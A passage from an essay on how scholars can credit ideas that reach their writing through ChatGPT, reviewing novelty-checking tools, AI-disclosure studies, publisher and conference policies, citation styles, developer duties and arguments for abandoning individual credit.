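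False alarms matter because someone has to read the papers a check turns up. If one in ten AI-assisted arguments repeated a published one, about 88 per cent of ClaimNov's rejections would be correct, compared with at most 22 per cent of AI-Scientist-v2's. ClaimNov seems to be accurate because it assesses each claim in a proposal separately. When the researchers removed that step and had the model compare the whole proposal with the nearest abstracts, the false-alarm rate rose from 1.5 to 11.8 per cent.

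ClaimNov did less well on ideas that AI systems had generated themselves. It rejected only 18 per cent of those that a separate labelling step had matched to one known paper, while the version without separate claims rejected 55 per cent. Those labels are less reliable than the deliberate disguises, so it isn't clear which version was closer to the truth. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) gives another reason for caution. When leading models judged 1,381 research ideas that experts had also judged, they gave reasons much like the experts' but often reached different verdicts.

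*Evaluating Novelty in AI-Generated Research Plans Using Multi-Workflow LLM Pipelines* (2026) reports more optimistic but inconclusive evidence that newer systems can reduce plagiarism. Six experts gave plans from these systems, including GPT Deep Research, an average of 4.17 out of 5 for novelty, compared with 2.17 for plans from an older approach in which a model revises its own ideas. But the researchers ran no automated search for similar papers, and reviewers who rate novelty can miss a disguised source, as Gupta and Pruthi's example shows.

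"We had no way of knowing" is a weaker excuse than it was in 2024, at least for recent papers in large databases. Smith's paper is harder to find, because a paper from 1975 may have no abstract and may exist online only as a poor scan. It would be unreasonable to expect writers to search thoroughly for every sentence that ChatGPT helped with. But if a paragraph makes the essay's main argument, they should search for each of its distinctive steps and ask someone who knows the older literature. Some debts are easy to find, like the one OpenAI's sphere-packing manuscript did not acknowledge.

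### Disclosing the use of AI

Disclosure can't give Smith her credit, but there are other good reasons for it. *On AI Disclosures* (Kretschmer, 2026) argues that journals and conferences urgently need to require detailed disclosure statements. Kretschmer reviewed for SODA 2027, an algorithms conference, and found that at least 12 of the 42 papers in his pile were poor and relied heavily on AI. One team admitted that models had written its entire paper and that the team had never read it. SODA required disclosure, but its rule was vague, and authors who broke it were rarely penalized.

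Disclosure also gives readers a reason to look for hidden sources. If the writers say that ChatGPT drafted the paragraph, a reader knows that Smith's work could have influenced it even if the writers never read her.

Many authors still don't disclose whether they used AI. In *On AI statements in mathematics papers*, De Bie (2026) checked all 152 papers that appeared in two areas of mathematics on a preprint server between 14 and 18 September 2026. There was no statement about AI in 85 of them (55.9 per cent). Authors reported using it for the mathematics in 53 (34.9 per cent) and only for other tasks, such as language or figures, in 8. In the remaining 6, they said they hadn't used it. De Bie thinks the true share that used AI for mathematics is probably higher, since some authors may have used it without saying so. He wrote to every paper's authors, and several promised to add a statement.

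Critics say that this singles out one kind of help. *The Disclosure Tax* (2026), an article from Washington University's mathematics department, points out that mathematicians don't footnote a colleague they talked to over coffee. It argues that authors should disclose what affects how a reader evaluates the result, and that a reader can check a proof without knowing where it came from. The argument is good for correctness but works less well for originality, because a correct proof can still use someone else's idea, and because mathematicians do often thank colleagues in their acknowledgements.

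Sophie Huiberts thinks most disclosures contain too little. In *AI-assisted Proofs Come with Additional Responsibilities*, Huiberts asks for a full methods section that reports, among other things, which papers the authors gave the model and what share of its attempts produced the key ideas. Authors would also ask the model afterwards where its ideas came from, and report both the answer and whether it was true.

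This is one of the few proposals that deal with provenance directly, although authors could confirm only that the named paper contains the idea, not that the model learned it there. The share of successful attempts may be more useful. If a model produces the idea in nearly every attempt, the idea probably didn't depend on anything special in the authors' prompts. Huiberts notes that the authors have to collect this information themselves, because once their own paper is public, later models may learn the idea from it.

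Authors occasionally use an AI statement to discuss where a model's ideas may have come from. On Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes one about a draft that had been online since January 2025. One of the draft's authors writes that, as they understand it, the draft "became a feed of the AI models" 18 months later. In July 2026, a student sent this author a 37-page AI-written comparison of the draft and a 7-page AI paper. Readers of the statement learn about a possible influence they would otherwise have missed, but the author is stating a belief and gives no evidence from training records.

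Private records avoid some of the problems with publishing every prompt. Sepehr Assadi, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, has his research group keep all prompts, responses and data they share with AI for each project. In *AI Policy* (2026), he says these records should be much more detailed than the published disclosure. In a dispute, they would serve the same purpose as the scholar's notebook.

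### What the rules require

Most publishers' rules are about responsibility and disclosure. According to Balospe's *Journal-policy landscape on AI authorship (2025–2026)*, the Committee on Publication Ethics (COPE), which advises journals, says authors must report which AI tool they used and how, and take full responsibility for what it wrote. Springer Nature also requires disclosure, except for copy-editing. Springer has told the editors of a journal De Bie works with that it will require AI statements for all new submissions by the end of 2026.

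The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) has moved in the other direction for writing. Under its updated policy, quoted in SIGCSE TS's *Policies on Generative AI, LLMs, and Related Tools*, authors must describe any AI they used to conduct the research but need not disclose help with writing. The ChatGPT paragraph is hard to classify under this policy because the writers asked for help with wording but may also have got an idea, and in a scholarly essay, working out the wording is often part of the research. FAccT, an ACM conference on fairness and accountability in computing, handles such cases better. Jacobs, Gama and colleagues (2026), in *Preparing for FAccT 2027*, say authors may now use AI to write text but must disclose substantive uses, including generating ideas. ICLR, a machine-learning conference, gives authors a list of research tasks and requires a section on how they used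 AI.

The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), which added a section on AI to its recommendations in January 2026, comes closest to addressing provenance. ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* warns that AI tools may use information from sources without proper attribution, and makes people responsible for citing appropriate sources and ensuring there is no plagiarism. *Use of AI by Authors* adds that authors should be able to assert that their paper contains no plagiarism, including in AI-produced text.

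Nobody who used ChatGPT could be certain of that. FOCS, another theoretical computer science conference, offers a sample disclosure with the same difficulty, in which the authors state that they "verified the correctness and originality of all content". They can check correctness line by line, but originality only as far as their search goes. The sensible reading of both rules is that authors must make a reasonable search.

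STOC, a leading conference in the same field, has gone further for 2027. Its *Explaining the New Policies* says AI has made it much easier to write papers about important problems without understanding them. The organisers expected 1,200 to 1,600 submissions, up from about 800. They limited each author to five papers and require a 20-to-30-minute video in which authors explain the work and what is new about it. Reviewers may use language models to check previous work. Submissions are public, mainly so that authors submit finished papers and reviewers can use AI without breaching confidentiality. This also allows someone like Smith, or a reader who knows her work, to complain before the conference accepts a paper.

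| Rules | What authors must do | Could this lead readers to Smith? |
|---|---|---|
| COPE, Springer Nature | Disclose how they used AI | Not by itself |
| ACM | Describe AI used in the research, but not in the writing | Not by itself |
| FAccT, ICLR | Disclose AI use in more detail | Not by itself |
| ICMJE | Disclose AI use, cite appropriate sources and rule out plagiarism | Yes, if their search finds her |
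| STOC 2027 | Disclose substantive use, explain what is new and post the paper publicly | Yes, if the authors, a reviewer or a reader finds her |

None of these rules requires authors to establish which training documents influenced an output. A rule that did would only encourage guesswork, because there is little anyone can do to trace that influence.

### Citing the model

Another option is to cite ChatGPT itself, as writers would cite a book. Style guides began to explain how within six months of its release. Blechinger compares three:

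- The Modern Language Association (MLA) leaves the author blank and starts the reference with the user's prompt.
- The American Psychological Association (APA) names OpenAI as the author.
- The Chicago Manual of Style lets ChatGPT stand in as the author, with OpenAI as the publisher, but keeps it out of the bibliography unless there is a stable link.

The best argument for citing ChatGPT is that it records where the words came from. With a stable link to the conversation, readers could also see what the writers asked and what they got. But the citation doesn't identify the sources the model learned from. If thousands of authors learned one researcher's argument from ChatGPT and followed APA style, OpenAI would receive thousands of citations for it and the researcher would receive none. ICMJE doesn't accept AI-generated material as a primary source.

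Anna Mills, a writing instructor, suggested a reference that begins "Unknown human authors statistically remixed by ChatGPT". Blechinger likes its symbolism but admits it is useless for finding anything. Unlike the APA version, it at least shows readers that somebody's work is missing.

### Putting the duty on developers

Earp and colleagues also ask whether developers should improve attribution. The best argument that they should is that developers hold the training data, the weights and the logs, and a change to one product could help millions of users. Todd Carpenter, in The Scholarly Kitchen, argues for building source documentation into AI systems because recognition is the most common reward researchers get for sharing their work, and without it they have less reason to publish. In May 2026, his standards organisation co-hosted a workshop on tracking how AI systems use scholarly content.

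The main objection to such a duty is that developers can't yet trace claims drawn from parametric memory to their sources. If regulators demanded a source for every claim, companies could comply by adding citations after the model had written its answer, a practice Carpenter already criticises. Readers might then mistake a matching paper for the source. A more realistic duty would be to keep records of retrieved pages and offer a search for earlier work that resembles an output, with the results labelled as similar work.

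An AI company that publishes its model's research has an author's duties as well as a developer's. A group of mathematicians asked their colleagues how AI companies should release results and received more than 600 replies. Their recommendations, *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), start from the norm that authors should understand an argument, check it themselves and take full responsibility for the paper. By that standard, a company that publishes its model's proof must search the literature itself rather than leave that to readers.

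### Giving up individual credit

The most radical answer is to stop treating ideas as belonging to individuals. Earp and colleagues end their paper by imagining scholarship that rewards new knowledge and social benefit instead of individual credit. Berry (2025) makes the fullest case for this answer in *Provenance Anxiety*, a direct reply to them. Berry argues that scholars have always assembled their work from half-remembered reading, lectures and conversations, and that a complete list of sources for an article would be longer than the article. Berry thinks citation mainly helps universities decide whom to hire, promote and fund. Language models have only made it harder to believe that anyone could trace every idea to its owner.

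Berry is right that complete attribution is impossible, and the evidence on human citation supports this. But partial attribution can be useful, because a reference list that omits many influences may still name the few papers that mattered most. Berry's claim that a model's output doesn't contain Smith's ideas "in any recoverable form" is too strong, because in this example a reader who knew Smith's paper would recognise her argument in the paragraph.

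The other difficulty is that universities would have to reorganise how they give credit before scholars gave it up. Berry accepts that this reorganisation is needed. While universities still hire people partly for their ideas, a scholar who gives up credit loses something that competitors keep. That loss is easier to bear for a famous professor than for someone with one good paper and a temporary contract.

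Qi Guo, a mathematician at Renmin University, suggests a less drastic change in *Evaluating mathematical merit* (2026). When evaluators judge a paper as a human contribution, they should subtract everything that standard AI tools could reproduce, even if a person did it by hand. The writers would then get no credit for the ChatGPT paragraph, which deals with the first of Earp and colleagues' two wrongs. But the rule could make the second one worse. If a model can reproduce a scholar's idea only because it trained on her preprint, an evaluator who tests the idea on that model would wrongly subtract it from her work too.

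Even if nobody cared about credit, readers would still need to find Smith's paper, because it would lead them to García's objection and Müller's reply.
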